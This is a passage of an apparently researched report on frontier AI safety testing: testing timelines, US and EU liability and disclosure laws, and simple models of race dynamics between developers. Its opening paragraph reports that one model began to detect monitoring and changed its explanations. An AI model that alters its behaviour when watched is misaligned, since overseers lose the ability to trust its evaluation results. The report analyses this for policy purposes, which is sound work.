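On one of OpenAI's safety benchmarks, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But Tom's Hardware reports that in another test, Astra began to detect when researchers were monitoring it and changed its explanations. A good score is weaker evidence of safety if the model may behave differently outside the test. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of the research group GovAI said published evaluations may not have reflected how companies used their models.

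Outside testers often have little time before a model's release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists testing periods since September 2024, most of which range from three working days to three weeks. An AI model compiled the list, and a person checked only part of it. According to one entry, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

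Flawed tests can shorten or lengthen the testing period, depending on the flaw. Suppose faults that tests cannot detect account for half of the expected harm of 100. A firm that knew this would stop after 3.2 months, because each month of testing would remove less harm, and the remaining harm would be 60. A firm that thought its tests could find every fault would continue for 4.6 months and believe that the remaining harm was 10, when it was 55. If the tests could find every fault but worked at half the usual speed, the firm would test for 6.4 months.

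A short testing period may therefore mean that a firm has little confidence in further tests, even if no rival is close. annawang's proposal suggests that tests may also become slower as models improve, because some problems appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

### Who pays for the harm

AI developers do not bear all the harm they may cause, and American law at the end of 2026 relies more on disclosure than on making them pay for that harm.

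AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California lets companies design their own safety practices, while government bodies check what the companies claim about them. Penalties under New York's RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the higher penalty is at most about two days' revenue.

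California's new audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not require developers to have an audit, but an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This rewards testing if the audit is thorough, but protection based on a superficial audit could weaken a company's reason to look for faults itself. Similarly, Rogers found that medical devices became safer after their makers lost a legal defence based on regulatory clearance.

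Laws that apply only to released products may also miss internal dangers. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that liability would delay public release but leave internal use unchanged, because internal use does not directly harm outsiders. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test with an unreleased model.

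### No minimum testing period

No law in force appears to set a minimum number of days for testing. The European Union comes closest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the binding AI Act, and it requires those that sign to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of suitable time for most evaluations. It also calls for companies to give outside evaluators adequate time.

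| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Requirement that bears on testing | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No minimum |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No minimum |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No minimum |
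| European code of practice | Voluntary | Full risk assessment before a model goes on the market | 20 business days, as an example |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in Congress | Review by the National Security Agency before release | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |

The American AI Security Act would come closest to a mandatory wait. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow a federal agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Several other federal bills would require audits or tests before release, but Tam's *United States* notes that none has yet become law. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but President Trump has resisted measures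 that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

A minimum testing period affects a race only if it is longer than the firms would test anyway. In the running example, the leader in an open race already tests for about four weeks, so a minimum of 20 business days would change almost nothing. A minimum of 60 days would reduce the expected harm at release from 63 to 37. Even 20 business days, however, would be longer than most of the real outside testing periods in the list by miclchen.

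### Two developers a few weeks apart

Suppose developer A has a model ready three weeks before developer B, and each can see the other's progress. In the running example, B would want to release first only after testing its model for 0.9 months. A can therefore test for about 1.6 months and release just before B would. The expected harm is 45, compared with 63 if both had been ready on the same day.

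If A could not see B and relied on the rate from Epoch's count, it would test for 2.0 months. If both companies expected to compete many more times and trusted each other to wait, they might wait until 4.6 months. In this case the testing period depends heavily on the value of a short lead, what each company can see, and whether there will be another round. An early access programme for defenders would help only until B released an equally capable model to everyone.

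### One developer a year ahead

If B's model will not be ready for a year, A can test for 4.6 months with no risk that B releases first, so a ban on racing would not change A's release date. If A bore only half the harm, it would stop testing after 3.2 months, so liability would matter more than competition. If A did not know how far ahead it was and assumed a hazard rate of 0.6 a month, it would release after only 2.0 months.

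A year's lead is long enough to give defenders a 24-week window, provided that nobody steals the model. But internal use also matters most in this case, because A could use its model to build several successors before outsiders had anything similar. A long wait before public release would not make that work safer.

For models on sale, the industry in 2026 is closer to the first case, with competitors weeks or a few months apart. The gaps between internal models may be larger.

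| Assumption | How well it fits in 2026 | What changes where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Being first pays | Partly. Commercial leads are short, but a lead in automated research might last | With a small prize, firms test for longer. With a lasting research lead, they race to build and use models internally |
| Release is one irreversible act | Fits open-weight models, but not hosted ones | Earlier or staged release can be reasonable |
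| Danger starts at release | Poorly | A longer testing period may not lower the total harm |
| Rivals see each other's progress | For released models, but mostly not for internal ones | Firms respond to an estimated threat and may rush without a close rival |
| A few similar firms compete once | There are few firms, but they compete every few months | Firms can sustain restraint, unless they expect a decisive round |
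| Testing lowers risk at a known rate | Poorly | A long test can give false confidence, and a short one need not be a sign of rivalry |
| The developer bears the harm | Only in part | Firms stop testing too early even without a rival |
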